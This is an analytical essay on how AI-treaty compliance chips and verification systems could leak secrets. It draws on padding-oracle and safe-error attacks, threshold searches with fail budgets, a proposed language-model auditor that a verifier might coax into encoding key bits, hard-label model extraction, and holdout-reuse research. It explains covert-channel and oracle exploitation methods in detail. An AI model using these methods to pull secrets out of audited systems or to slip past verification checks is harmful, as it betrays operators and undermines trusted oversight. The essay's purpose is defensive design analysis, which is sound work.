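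Prior knowledge reduces the number of questions needed, as it did in the search for eight adjacent pods. It also helps against newer "post-quantum" methods of agreeing on a key, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. In ML-KEM-768, one version of the American standard, the secret key contains 768 whole numbers from −2 to 2. Out of every 16, on average six are 0, four are 1, four are −1, one is 2 and one is −2. If a server reuses its key and skips a check that the standard requires, an attacker can send malformed messages and see whether the connection still works, which depends on one of the secret numbers. The most efficient order is to ask first whether the number is 0, then whether it is 1, then −1, and finally whether it is 2 or −2. If the attacker could use malformed messages to ask exactly these questions, each number would take 2.125 questions on average, and the whole key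 would take 1,632.

Assuming one question an hour, an invented rate that would be generous for a treaty, shows how much these attacks differ. The third row of the table is a later improvement from *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks On Cryptographic Hardware* (Bardou, Focardi, Steel and others, 2012).

| Attack | What it recovers | Questions | Time at one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaudenay | One 8-byte block | about 1,024 | 6 weeks |
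| Bleichenbacher | A message under a 1,024-bit key | about 1 million | 120 years |
| Steel | The same | about 14,500 (median) | 20 months |
| Manger | The same, in the newer format | about 1,100 | 6½ weeks |

### Attacks on products in use

Steel and his co-workers attacked security tokens and smartcards, small devices built to keep secret keys inside. Many of them can import a key in encrypted form. The device decrypts the key and stores it without revealing it, but returns an error if the padding is wrong. The team cut the median number of questions from about 163,000 to 14,500 by choosing better multipliers early in the search. Steel reported times for five products, from 13 minutes on the RSA SecurID 800 to 92 minutes on the Gemalto Cyberflex when each device used its long-term key. Three other products he listed withstood both this attack and a version of Vaudenay's, where the attacks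 could be tried.

The improved attack needed a median of 3,768 questions against devices that checked the format most leniently and 12.5 million against those that checked it most strictly. A strict check accepts so few altered messages that finding each accepted one takes far more questions. The leak also need not come from the device itself. The software supplied with the Estonian national identity card wrote padding errors to a log file that any user of the computer could read.

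Only one of the devices, the SecurID 800, supported the newer format, and it still accepted the old one with the same key. An attacker could therefore keep sending questions in the old format. Compliance chips could have the same weakness if an update added a safer test but left earlier approved tests in force.

The flaw also persisted on the web. Before Bleichenbacher's paper appeared, Hal Finney checked three web servers for him and found that only one leaked no information. One of the others checked only the format, and the other made all the right checks but sent different error messages. Nearly two decades later, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2017), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, found the same flaw on almost a third of the 100 most popular web domains, including those of Facebook and PayPal. They traced it to products from at least eight vendors and open-source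 projects. To prove that it was exploitable, they signed a message with facebook.com's private key. Their 2018 version of the paper recommended dropping this use of RSA from TLS instead of repairing it again.

Closing the connection after an error did not protect these servers. Bleichenbacher had noted that a server sends an alert and closes the connection when the format is wrong, but by then the attacker has the answer and can open a new connection. The server uses the same RSA key for every connection, so the attacker can continue the search. Vaudenay's attacker was in a worse position because each new TLS session uses new keys. A fail budget for compliance chips therefore has to last as long as the secret is in use. If the hardware resets its count every month or with every new inspection team while the same job keeps running, the verifier can continue the search.

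### When silence is the answer

A device can leak a bit without sending anything. Vaudenay pointed out that in IPsec, a protocol for protecting internet traffic, the receiver discards a message with invalid padding and only logs it. He thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could learn one bit from the receiver's inactivity.

Yen and Joye took this further with what cryptographers call a safe-error attack. The attacker disturbs a device during a computation, for instance by corrupting a stored number just before the device either overwrites it or uses it, depending on one bit of the secret key. The result is correct if the device overwrites the number and wrong if the device uses it. A final check that stops the device from releasing wrong results doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can work out the key bit from whether a result comes out. They then repeat the procedure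 for the next bit.

The same problem arises in a design for AI treaties. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) extends the network-tap proposal into a full verification system. It is a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. In this system, the operator feeds selected records into an isolated room that contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set repeats the computation and applies the compliance test. The verdict leaves the room only if all the sets agree.

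This arrangement stops the verifier's computers from sending out anything except the agreed verdict, but they can still block it. Cankaya, citing Yen and Joye, warns that a dishonest computer could deliberately give a wrong result, so that the comparison fails and no verdict appears. If it does this only when the hidden data have some property, the verifier learns from the missing verdict that they do. Cankaya counts one bit per deliberate fault and proposes that the parties agree in advance on a rate of faults above which suspicion is raised. He does not propose a figure, and lists the acceptable leakage from technical failures and retries as an open question. Allowing no faults would be hard, since honest equipment also fails sometimes.

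One bit per fault may be too low an estimate, because the timing of a fault can also carry information. In the example of the undisclosed job, if its eight pods are adjacent, they have 1,017 possible positions. If the verifier's computers can work out the position from the records and count the checks, they could work correctly in all 1,017 checks except the one whose number matches the position. The operator would see one unexplained disagreement, while the verifier would learn the location, which is about ten bits of information. Similarly, up to three faults in 1,000 checks could carry as much as 27 bits. Cankaya's design includes wiping memory, which could stop the computers from counting, but they could instead use a date or any other label that identifies the check. A fault budget therefore has to account for the number of checks as well as the number of faults.

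If two sets of computers could outvote the third, the verifier's machines could no longer block a verdict, which would close this channel. But the operator and the third party could then overrule the verifier, which would defeat the purpose of giving the verifier its own equipment.

Even honest failures may give the verifier more information than a plain "fail" would. In Cankaya's design, a check can also stop early because a record is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint, because repeating the computation gives a different result, or because the computers disagree. With "pass" and "fail", this makes five possible outcomes, so an answer can carry up to 2.3 bits. The extra detail resembles the distinct error messages that attackers have used to break into web servers.

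### Which conditions a treaty would share

All of these attacks need something the questioner can alter, enough tries, and a refusal that looks different from an acceptance. Of these authors, only Cankaya discusses AI treaties, so applying the others' results to compliance chips is an inference.

The verifier could not alter the operator's records, because the hardware signs them or stores their fingerprints, but this gives less protection than it seems to. In Vaudenay's attack, the attacker also leaves the intercepted block unchanged and alters only the block in front of it. In a compliance check, the verifier can similarly change the threshold, the time window and the set of chips while the hidden records stay the same. Each verdict then shows whether the records pass under those settings.

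The main difference is that an intercepted message never changes, so an attacker can spend weeks on it, while the total for the running job in the example grows by about 0.4% a day. If the verifier asked one question a day about the total so far, ten questions would take ten days. The total would grow by about 4% in that time, which is too much for a search that aims to be accurate to 1%. The verifier can avoid this by asking about a period that has already ended, such as last March, because those records stay fixed for as long as the hardware keeps them.

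Cankaya argues that keeping such records makes evasion harder, because the verifier can re-examine them with better software and an evader would have to anticipate what that software might detect. But the records also give a verifier who wants secrets unlimited time to finish a search. A treaty could reduce this conflict by having the hardware destroy detailed records once both sides have accepted the verdict for a given period, but the verifier would then lose the chance to catch old violations.

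The secrets also differ in size: an attacker on RSA has to recover about a thousand bits before a message becomes readable, whereas the location of the eight pods takes only about 65 bits to specify, even if they are scattered over the site. The query counts from cryptography therefore overstate how many questions a verifier would need to learn a short secret. Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter where verifier-controlled machines handle model weights and customer data.

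A treaty verifier is a known party whose questions both sides can record, whereas the operator of a web server may not know who is sending it malformed messages. If the chips' operator saw the thresholds in the verifier's questions closing in on a single value, it would know that the verifier was working out that value. It might still be unable to object, because each question might be lawful by itself.

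### The repairs and their equivalents

Cryptographers prefer to prevent these attacks by rejecting altered messages before processing them. Vaudenay proposed that senders pad a message, then authenticate and encrypt it, so that the receiver can check its authenticity before looking at the padding. He had at first thought this excessive, but changed his mind when David Wagner showed him an attack on a weaker repair. In the same year, Black and Urtubia (2002) also argued for authenticated encryption in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*. TLS already offered an authentication code, but it did not stop the attack because senders added the padding after computing the code, so the receiver had to check the padding first.

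A compliance chip could apply the same rule to questions. Before reading any record, it would check that the exact question, including the program, threshold, dates and set of chips, carried valid signatures. It would reject any other question without touching the hidden data, so the rejection could reveal nothing about that data. But authentication protects a message because the attacker does not hold the key, and in a treaty the attacker may be the verifier, who signs questions legitimately. The check therefore protects the operator only if the operator must also sign each question.

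The other repair is to make all failures look alike. Since February 2003, the widely used encryption library OpenSSL has computed the authentication code even when the padding is wrong, so both kinds of failure take nearly the same time. A job that uses many chips leaves a longer log, which takes longer to add up, so a compliance chip should likewise release its verdict at a fixed time instead of when the sum is ready. It should also run every test to the end, even when an early result has settled the verdict. Cankaya proposes that the operator's own equipment forward each message from the isolated room at batched or random times, to hide when the verifier's machines finished.

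Making all failures look the same also makes them harder to diagnose. Manger observed that if attackers learn less from an error, so do the developers and support staff who have to fix it. This would be a bigger problem in a treaty, because the parties need to know whether a failure came from a fault or from cheating. Cankaya wants them to agree on escalating levels of disclosure that end in a firm attribution to one or the other. A workable compromise might be for the hardware to give the same "no verdict" message for every kind of failure and release the cause only when both sides open an investigation. Each time the verifier wanted to know more, it would then have to use up part of a limited allowance and draw attention to itself.

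Manger thought it fragile to rely on identical error responses, secret logs and careful timing, and preferred formats that leave the receiver no decision to make about the structure of the hidden text. The later history of RSA supports him, since many vendors failed to hide a well-known difference. A compliance check can't avoid making a decision about the hidden data, but its designers can make sure that the decision concerns only the treaty limit, so that missing records, unusual file formats or an unexpectedly long log never change what the verifier sees.

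## What can be read out if the verifier writes the test?

A chip that decides only whether a total exceeds the treaty limit can leak only facts that affect the total. Some designers want much broader tests. Cankaya would let the isolated room accept arbitrary screening programs at any time, partly because treaty rules will change and partly because forbidden uses of a model are hard to define in advance. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an auditor loads its own confidential code and test data into secure hardware, next to the operator's model.

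A verifier that writes the test can read a chosen file one bit at a time instead of searching with thresholds and dates. Its first program returns "pass" if the first bit is 0 and "fail" if it is 1. A second program does the same for the second bit, and so on to the end of the file.

### Which secrets are short enough

Each question yields one bit, so the time needed to read out a secret depends on its length. The table compares invented rates of one question a second, which no treaty would allow, and one an hour.

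| Secret | Questions | At one a second | At one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the code uses a named technique | 1 | 1 second | 1 hour |
| Number of layers in the model, up to 256 | 8 | 8 seconds | 8 hours |
| Day on which training began, within a known year | 9 | 9 seconds | 9 hours |
| A 128-bit encryption key | 128 | 2 minutes | 5 days |
| One page of source code (3,000 characters) | 24,000 | 7 hours | 3 years |
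| Weights of a network with 10⁵ parameters, 8 bits each | 800,000 | 9 days | 90 years |
| Weights of a model with 10¹² parameters, 8 bits each | 8 × 10¹² | 250,000 years | 900 million years |

The verifier could not practically read out the weights of a very large model. Even if every parameter were rounded to a single bit, which would badly damage the model, reading them all at one question a second would take about 32,000 years. Reading the 8-bit weights would take about 250 years if all 1,024 guarantee processors in the example answered one question a second and the verifier divided the file among them.

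The verifier can read out everything in the top half of the table. Architecture choices also take few questions. If a developer made ten design decisions, each among eight known options, 30 questions would reveal all of them. The number of questions needed depends on how many possibilities the verifier can't already rule out, which may be far fewer than the length of the file suggests. It takes 20 questions to find out which of a million known datasets the operator trained on, and only one to find out whether the operator's model is a copy of one the verifier already has, even though the weights run to trillions of bits.

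A technique unknown to outsiders is harder to extract, because the verifier can't ask about it by name. It would have to read out the code or a description, which takes thousands of questions per page. A program that compressed the text first could cut that number several-fold, but the verifier would still need far more questions than it takes to confirm a technique it already suspects.

Encryption keys need special care because a short key can decrypt a large amount of data. FlexHEG processors encrypt the data that leaves each chip. If a verifier had recorded that traffic and a test program could read the key, 128 yes/no questions might be enough to decrypt the whole recording. Cankaya avoids this by never letting confidential data leave the facility, even in encrypted form. In other designs, the hardware should at least store keys where no test program can reach them.

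### Questions in plain language

To write a program that reads out a secret, the verifier has to know where the operator keeps it and in what format. The verifier doesn't need to know this if it can ask questions in ordinary language. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype that audits private files, such as a company's source code, with three software agents. The Verifier works for the party that wants the audit and uses a language model to break a broad question, such as whether some code does what a published paper describes, into a series of simple ones. The Prover belongs to the owner of the files and lists, searches or hands over files on request. The Auditor, which also uses a language model, reads the files and answers the Verifier's questions. It is meant to run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the machine's owner can't look into.

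The Auditor may answer only True, False, Unsure or Error, and a fixed filter blocks anything else, so the Verifier never receives a reason. Each session begins with a ticket from the Prover that limits the number of questions (the suggested cap is 40) and the number of file requests the Auditor can make per question (for example, 50). The Prover and the Auditor both sign a running fingerprint of everything that passes between them, so the operator can't alter a file halfway through or later deny having supplied it. When the session ends, the operator receives a record of all the questions and the Auditor's reasoning that only the operator can decrypt. The operator would therefore see an abusive verifier's full list of questions only after the Auditor had answered them.

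Rowstron tested the prototype on 21 public codebases that accompany computer science papers, treating the code as if it were private. He used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the language model and emulated the secure hardware. For each codebase, the Verifier had to settle five matters, including whether the code implemented the paper, whether it produced the paper's results and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and 23 to 54 yes/no questions.

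On the first two matters, the Verifier gave the expected "yes" in 37 of 42 cases. Rowstron inspected the other five and judged those verdicts correct too, because the code was incomplete. When he gave the Verifier the wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no". The remaining three matters concerned only the code, so changing the paper should have made no difference, yet 18 of those 63 answers changed. A coding tool that he gave full access to the papers and the code disagreed with 11 of the 105 original answers, none of them on the first two matters. The method is therefore good at telling whether a document describes a codebase, but less reliable on questions of quality.

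The audits also show how much someone who knows what to ask can learn from a few dozen answers. For a scheduling system called ALPS, the Verifier asked 52 questions and never saw the code. Its report listed the three learning methods in the code, named the programming languages of two components and pointed out that the necessary changes to the Linux kernel were missing. The Verifier knew what to look for from the published paper, and it sometimes guessed wrong. In another audit, it mistook a project with a large C++ test suite for one written mainly in Python. A rival state would seldom have a paper to work from, but it might have information from a former employee or a stolen presentation. In a simpler test, Rowstron asked whether any file imported Flask, a common web library, and had the correct answer after one question and 42 seconds. Whether the code used a particular unreleased training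 method would be the same kind of question.

### Does the 80-bit limit hold?

Rowstron anticipated that a verifier might read out a secret key bit by bit, asking whether the first bit is 1, then asking about the next bit, and so on. His defence is to cap the number of questions. Each answer is one of four and reveals at most two bits, so 40 questions release at most 80 bits. He concludes that a verifier could not reconstruct model weights or a 256-bit key.

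That is clearly right for the weights. A 256-bit key would be safe after one session, because at least 176 bits would still be unknown, but a 128-bit key might not be. Suppose the verifier could persuade the Auditor to use its four possible answers as a code, with each answer standing for a different pair of bits. After 40 questions, only 48 bits of the 128-bit key would be unknown, and ordinary computers can try every combination of 48 bits. If the Auditor answered only True or False, 88 bits would still be unknown, which is too many to try.

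The 80-bit figure also leaves out information carried by the timing of answers. In Rowstron's simpler tests, answers took between 16 and 126 seconds, and a verifier that could influence the delay could use it to extract more information. He suggests holding every answer for a fixed time, such as 20 minutes, but didn't build this in. He also doesn't report a serious attempt to extract secrets. When he had the system audit its own code, the audit found only a low-quality attempt to test what information the system could leak. An earlier self-audit had found that the code did not yet contain the question limit described in the draft paper, so an operator who relies on such a limit should check that the software enforces it.

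The cap applies to a single session. At 40 True or False answers a session, a verifier would need four sessions to read a 128-bit key and seven to read a 256-bit one. The Auditor stores nothing between sessions, so one audit can't influence the next, but the Auditor also can't count earlier questions. Only the operator can count them, since it issues the tickets, keeps a log and decides whether to accept another audit. An operator can refuse a verifier that keeps coming back, but this would be much harder under a treaty that treats refusal as a violation.

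A cap on questions can't block misuse while allowing honest audits if the honest audits need more questions. The 21 audits averaged 38 questions, and seven needed more than 40, so a cap of 40 would have cut those seven short if each audit had to fit into one session. Yet in the example of the undisclosed training job, a verifier with other aims would need only 29 answers to learn the job's size to within 1%, its starting date and, if its eight pods are adjacent, its location.

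Rowstron mentions that the operator could also approve each question before the Auditor answers it. A treaty version would need other changes, because in his tests the Auditor sent the files it read to Google's model over the internet, which few states would accept. He used Google's model because smaller ones that fit inside the secure hardware performed worse. Cankaya thinks the software could be moved to his isolated room, where the parties would not have to trust the same chip.

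### Testing the operator's model

Many treaty checks would run the operator's model instead of reading its files. "Does it score below Y on this test of dangerous knowledge?" is another threshold question, with exam questions in place of chips. Schnabl and colleagues ran a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, inside Amazon's secure hardware on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The auditor's code output one overall score per test, such as 51.4% of general-knowledge questions answered correctly. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry up to ten bits, while a yes/no answer on whether the model scored below Y carries at most one.

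In this design the auditor shares its code with the regulator but not with the operator. The hardware isolates the code to keep it from tampering with the rest of the system, but Schnabl and colleagues describe no check on what the overall result may encode. If the code could read the weights, a dishonest auditor could use it to calculate a "score" from them. The researchers do name a later gap, which is that members of the public who use the audited model might extract information about it through their prompts. Those users receive whole replies, which carry far more information than a verdict.

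Baker and colleagues suggested letting a test run the model but not read its weights. The verifier could still write an exam with a single question, and the verdict would then show whether the model answered it correctly. If the question asked for a detail found only in one secret document, a correct answer would suggest that the operator had trained the model on that document. A minimum exam length would not prevent this, because the verifier could pad the exam with questions whose results it already knew, just as it could pad a set of pods.

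### Rebuilding a network from its labels

Enough answers of this kind can reveal the network itself, at least if it is small. In what researchers call the "hard-label" setting, the attacker chooses the inputs and sees only the final classification, such as "dog" or "car", without the numerical scores behind it. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that in theory uses labels alone to recover a functionally equivalent network, one that behaves like the original. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network of 100,000 parameters. Soon afterwards, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2024) presented an attack whose running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of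 exponentially.

These attacks work on ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network acts as a linear formula, so the border between "dog" inputs and "car" inputs consists of flat pieces. The attacker starts with one input of each kind and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it reaches the border, then looks for places where the border bends. At each bend, some unit switches between states, and the angle between the flat pieces gives information about that unit's weights.

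Some units almost never switch. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that one unit that is nearly always on can stop the attack until the attacker recovers that unit's parameters, and that ignoring the unit leaves a significant error in the copy. Catching such a unit switching becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, so they concluded that the attack does not always run in polynomial time.

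Work in 2026 has made the attacks faster and more general. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the slow step in which the attacker groups the bends by the unit that caused them. The change sped up extraction by several orders of magnitude on simple fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a 1990s image classifier with about 60,000 parameters. Papers from September 2026, including *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), deal with attackers who don't know the network's architecture in advance.

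These attacks are far from working on a frontier model. A model with 10¹² parameters is ten million times larger than the network that Chen and colleagues extracted in several hours, and much deeper. The attacks find the border by changing an input in tiny steps, but a language model's input is made of whole words or pieces of words, with nothing in between. The attacks would also need too many verdicts. At one bit a verdict, recovering 100,000 parameters to 16 bits each takes at least about 1.6 million verdicts, or more than 180 years at one an hour. The attacks need more than this because they have to search separately for each point on the border. Better algorithms can reduce the computing time but not the minimum number of verdicts.

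### How much are a few bits worth?

For model weights, the figures above support Baker and colleagues' argument that a pass/fail output has too little bandwidth for theft. However, Cankaya warns about leaks of fewer than ten bits from the isolated room, so low bandwidth may not prevent every harmful leak.

He accepts a looser standard for the operator's own servers. There he thinks it more practical to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them, because anyone secretly using those servers for AI work would have to move a useful amount of data in and out. The stricter standard applies to the isolated room because the verifier's own machines read the secrets there.

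How much one bit can reveal depends on who chooses it. One bit taken at random from the weights of a large model is worthless. But a machine that can read everything can work out the answer to any yes/no question and release only that answer. It could report whether the defence ministry used the model last week, or whether the new model outperforms the verifier's own. The one-bit limit is a useful second safeguard if the operator can read the test and confirm that it computes only what the treaty covers. If the test is secret, the limit is the main safeguard, and it does not protect any short secret.

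Cankaya's design gives the operator some control over the choice of test, because the operator's own computers repeat each check and the operator must therefore have a copy of the screening program. He suggests that a "fail" could include the fingerprint of the suspicious record. Singling out one record among a million can convey up to 20 bits, so the operator should also check how the program picks the record.

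Showing the operator the whole test would make it easier for the operator to cheat. A compromise would be to publish the program and keep only the exam questions secret. The program would be limited to sending questions to the model, marking the answers and comparing the score with Y. The verifier then couldn't read keys, dates or source code unless the model had memorised them. The verifier could still learn what the model knows by asking well-chosen exam questions one at a time.

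## What does research on reusable test sets show about questions that depend on earlier answers?

Test sets in machine learning also become less reliable when researchers reuse them. Researchers train a model on one part of their data and keep the rest as a "holdout" to test whether the model works on examples it has not seen. The first test is fair because nothing about the model depends on the holdout. But if the researchers adjust the model after seeing its score and test it on the same holdout again, they are partly fitting it to those particular examples. After many rounds, the score can rise even though the model works no better on new data.

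Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, cite competitions run by the company Kaggle, in which participants submit models for the same prediction problem. Kaggle scores each submission on a fixed test set, and participants use the scores to improve their next entries. At the end, Kaggle scores the best entries on unused data, and comparing the two sets of scores often shows that the entries had overfitted to the old test set. The textbook remedy is to collect fresh data for every test, which is expensive because 100 tests need 100 times as much data.

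*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which every example had 10,000 random numbers as its attributes and a randomly chosen label, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a vote. The resulting classifier predicted more than 63% of the holdout labels correctly.

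A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, explains the figure. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes would pass the double check by luck. Each would have a correlation of only about 0.015 with the holdout labels, but a combined vote of all 500 would match those labels about 63% of the time. The analyst had used the holdout to pick the attributes, so it could no longer serve as an independent test of them.

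An analyst who reuses a holdout (a test set) is in much the same position as a verifier who keeps questioning a chip, because both choose each question based on earlier answers. Research on holdouts examines how many such questions an analyst can ask of a dataset before the answers become misleading. Its most useful result for compliance chips concerns yes/no answers.

### Counting the possible transcripts

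The method, SparseValidate, comes from the second of these papers. The analyst may submit any program that reads the holdout and returns a single bit, such as whether a model's accuracy is below a certain figure. SparseValidate stops answering after m questions in total or B answers that report a failure, whichever comes first. In the terms used for compliance chips, m is a query budget and B is a fail budget.

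Without a fail budget, 300 questions have 2³⁰⁰ possible transcripts. A fail budget of 2 removes nearly all of them. The transcript is then fully described by which questions failed, and there are C(m, j) ways for exactly j of the m questions to fail. The number of possible transcripts is therefore

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, B).

With m = 300 questions and at most B = 2 fails, one transcript has no fails, 300 have one and 44,850 have two, for a total of 45,151. Specifying one of them takes about 15.5 bits instead of 300. Most of that information lies in which questions failed, since the number of fails could be only 0, 1 or 2. The same calculation gave the 27 bits that three deliberate faults in 1,000 checks could carry out of Cankaya's isolated room. Doubling the number of questions to 600 would add only two bits, whereas allowing a third fail would add more than six.

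Short transcripts keep a holdout reliable because they limit how many different questions could come up. The first question is fixed, the second depends only on the first verdict, and so on, so all the possible questions form a tree that exists before anyone looks at the holdout. (If the analyst makes random choices, the argument applies to each possible set of choices separately.) A tree of yes/no questions with 45,151 possible endings contains 45,150 questions. The analyst will ask at most 300 of them, but the holdout is as safe as if the analyst had written out all 45,150 in advance. Statisticians handle a fixed list by adding up the chances that each question gives a misleading answer.

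Dwork and colleagues show that if a question chosen in advance has at most a chance β of failing on a randomly drawn holdout, then a question that the analyst chooses after seeing earlier verdicts has at most a chance ℓβ of failing, where ℓ is the number of possible transcripts up to that point. (Their printed formula for ℓ counts one question too many, which makes the bound slightly looser than their proof allows.) With β at one in a million and the budgets above, the last question has at most about a 4.5% chance of failing.

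A fail budget removes most of the extra data needed to let an analyst react to earlier answers. Suppose an analyst asks 300 yes/no questions about the accuracy of different models, and wants a 95% chance that every model's holdout accuracy is within ten percentage points of its true accuracy. By a standard formula, the chance of at least one larger error is at most 2N·e^(−2τ²n), where N is the number of possible questions, n is the number of examples in the holdout and τ is the tolerance, here 0.1. A list of questions fixed in advance then needs about 470 examples. Adaptive questioning needs about 720 with a fail budget of 2 and about 10,600 without one.

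### Searching with few fails

A verifier looking for a secret needs a different transcript for each possibility it wants to tell apart, so the sum above also limits the threshold search. In a puzzle-book version of this problem, someone with two identical eggs wants to find the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which an egg survives a fall. An egg can be reused until it breaks. There are 101 possible answers, and 13 drops with at most two breakages have only 92 possible outcomes, so 13 drops are not always enough. Fourteen drops have 106 possible outcomes and are always enough.

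In the threshold search, the verifier wants to know which of 695 intervals contains the size of the undisclosed training job. With a fail budget of 1, it can ask nothing more after the first "fail", so it has to start at the top of the range and lower the threshold one interval at a time. If it skipped any intervals and then received a "fail", it would not know which interval contained the job's size. The search takes up to 694 questions, as many as submitting every threshold in advance.

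With a fail budget of 2, the verifier can take larger steps. It sets the first threshold 37 intervals below the top. After a "fail", the job is in one of those 37 intervals, and the verifier works down through them one at a time with its remaining fail. After a "pass", it moves down another 36 intervals, then 35, and so on. Each step is one interval shorter because the verifier has one question fewer left to check the intervals it skipped. This covers 704 intervals in 37 questions, while 36 questions would cover only 667.

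The job in the example has used 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations so far. It passes question 9, where the threshold is about 5.2 × 10²⁵, and gets its first "fail" on question 10, where the threshold is about 4.0 × 10²⁵, so its size lies between the two. The verifier then lowers the threshold from 5.2 × 10²⁵ in smaller steps and gets the second "fail" on question 19. The hardware stops answering at that point, but the verifier already knows the job's size to within 1%.

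| Fail budget | Most questions needed to find the job's size to within 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 694 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 6 or more | 10 |

A fail budget therefore slows this search substantially only if it is 1 or 2. Even a budget of 1 gives limited protection if the verifier accepts a rougher answer. With 300 questions and one permitted fail, there are 301 possible transcripts, so the verifier can divide the range into 301 intervals and learn the size to within about 2.3%. With two permitted fails, it could learn the size to within 0.02%.

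### Thresholdout

SparseValidate reports that a check has failed but not what the correct figure is. Thresholdout, from the same paper, also supplies the correct figure. The analyst has full access to the training data and asks questions whose answers are averages, such as the share of examples a model classifies correctly. The method has a tolerance T, for example 0.04, and a budget B. It works as follows.

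1. Before the first question, Thresholdout adds a random amount to T and keeps the result as its working tolerance.
2. For each question, it calculates the average on the training set and the average on the holdout. It compares the gap between them with the working tolerance, to which it adds a fresh random amount each time.
3. If the gap is within the tolerance, it returns the training average. The analyst could have calculated that without help, so the only news is that the holdout roughly agrees.
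4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added. It then draws a new working tolerance and reduces the budget by one.

Thresholdout stops answering when its budget of corrections runs out. Suppose a model scores 63% on the training set. If it scores 61% on the holdout, the analyst will probably receive 63%, and the budget will stay the same. If it scores 50% on the holdout, the analyst receives a figure near 50% and has one fewer correction left.

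Without the random amounts, the tolerance would be exactly 0.04 every time, and an analyst could work out the holdout average precisely by submitting slightly different questions until the type of answer switched, as in the verifier's threshold search. With this noise, Thresholdout satisfies differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one item of the hidden data changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor. The factor depends on the budget, the amount of noise and the size of the holdout, but not on the number of questions. The analyst can therefore ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size.

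Dwork and colleagues repeated their random-label experiment with Thresholdout, and the classifier no longer appeared to work. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 0.04, the method's tolerance. In a second experiment, they made 20 of the 10,000 attributes weakly related to the labels, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so the method did not hide every real pattern.

The Thresholdout experiments used a different kind of noise and a lower tolerance than the proof allows, and the paper warns that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. With 300 questions, two corrections, a tolerance of ten percentage points and a 95% chance of success, the theorem requires a holdout of about 3 million examples. Counting transcripts required about 720 for a similar task with yes/no answers. Thresholdout gives more than a yes/no answer and protects individual records, but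 at small scale its guarantee requires far more examples.

### The Ladder

Kaggle limited overfitting mainly by restricting how often participants could submit, and to some extent by rounding their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that the rounding achieved little. A participant can submit lists of random labels, keep those that get at least half the answers right, and combine them by majority vote. By a rough calculation, 400 such submissions on a test set of 4,000 labels would produce a list that appears about 57% accurate but would do no better than guessing on new data. The apparent gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, but the scores of random lists on 4,000 labels vary by about 0.01, so the rounded scores still show which lists did better than half.

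Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that releases a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a participant can beat a margin of 0.05 only about 20 times. The transcript of released scores can therefore be described by listing the few submissions that set a new record and their rounded scores. By Blum and Hardt's formula, the transcript for 1,000 submissions with this margin takes at most about 360 bits, while 1,000 scores with five decimal places could carry about 16,600 bits. The error of the published best score grows at most with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test set. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of k/n.

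Blum and Hardt simulated the random-label attack on 4,000 labels and found that the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so random submissions soon stop revealing new information. They also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a contest for predicting photo quality. The rankings almost matched Kaggle's, with only a few neighbouring places changed among the top ten. Participants had overfitted little in that contest, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does not distort the rankings of an honest competition.

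The Ladder's simplest version assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Allies who pool their answers would get around separate fail budgets in the same way. Three states with two fails each would have six in total, enough to find the job's size in ten questions. All verifiers therefore have to share one fail budget for each set of chips and period under inspection.

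### How many averages can stay accurate?

All these methods restrict what the analyst is told. If a system instead tries to answer every question with an accurate average, the number of questions it can answer reliably grows exponentially with n, the number of records, provided the analyst fixes the questions in advance. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that when questions can depend on earlier answers, no practical algorithm remains reliable beyond about n³ questions.

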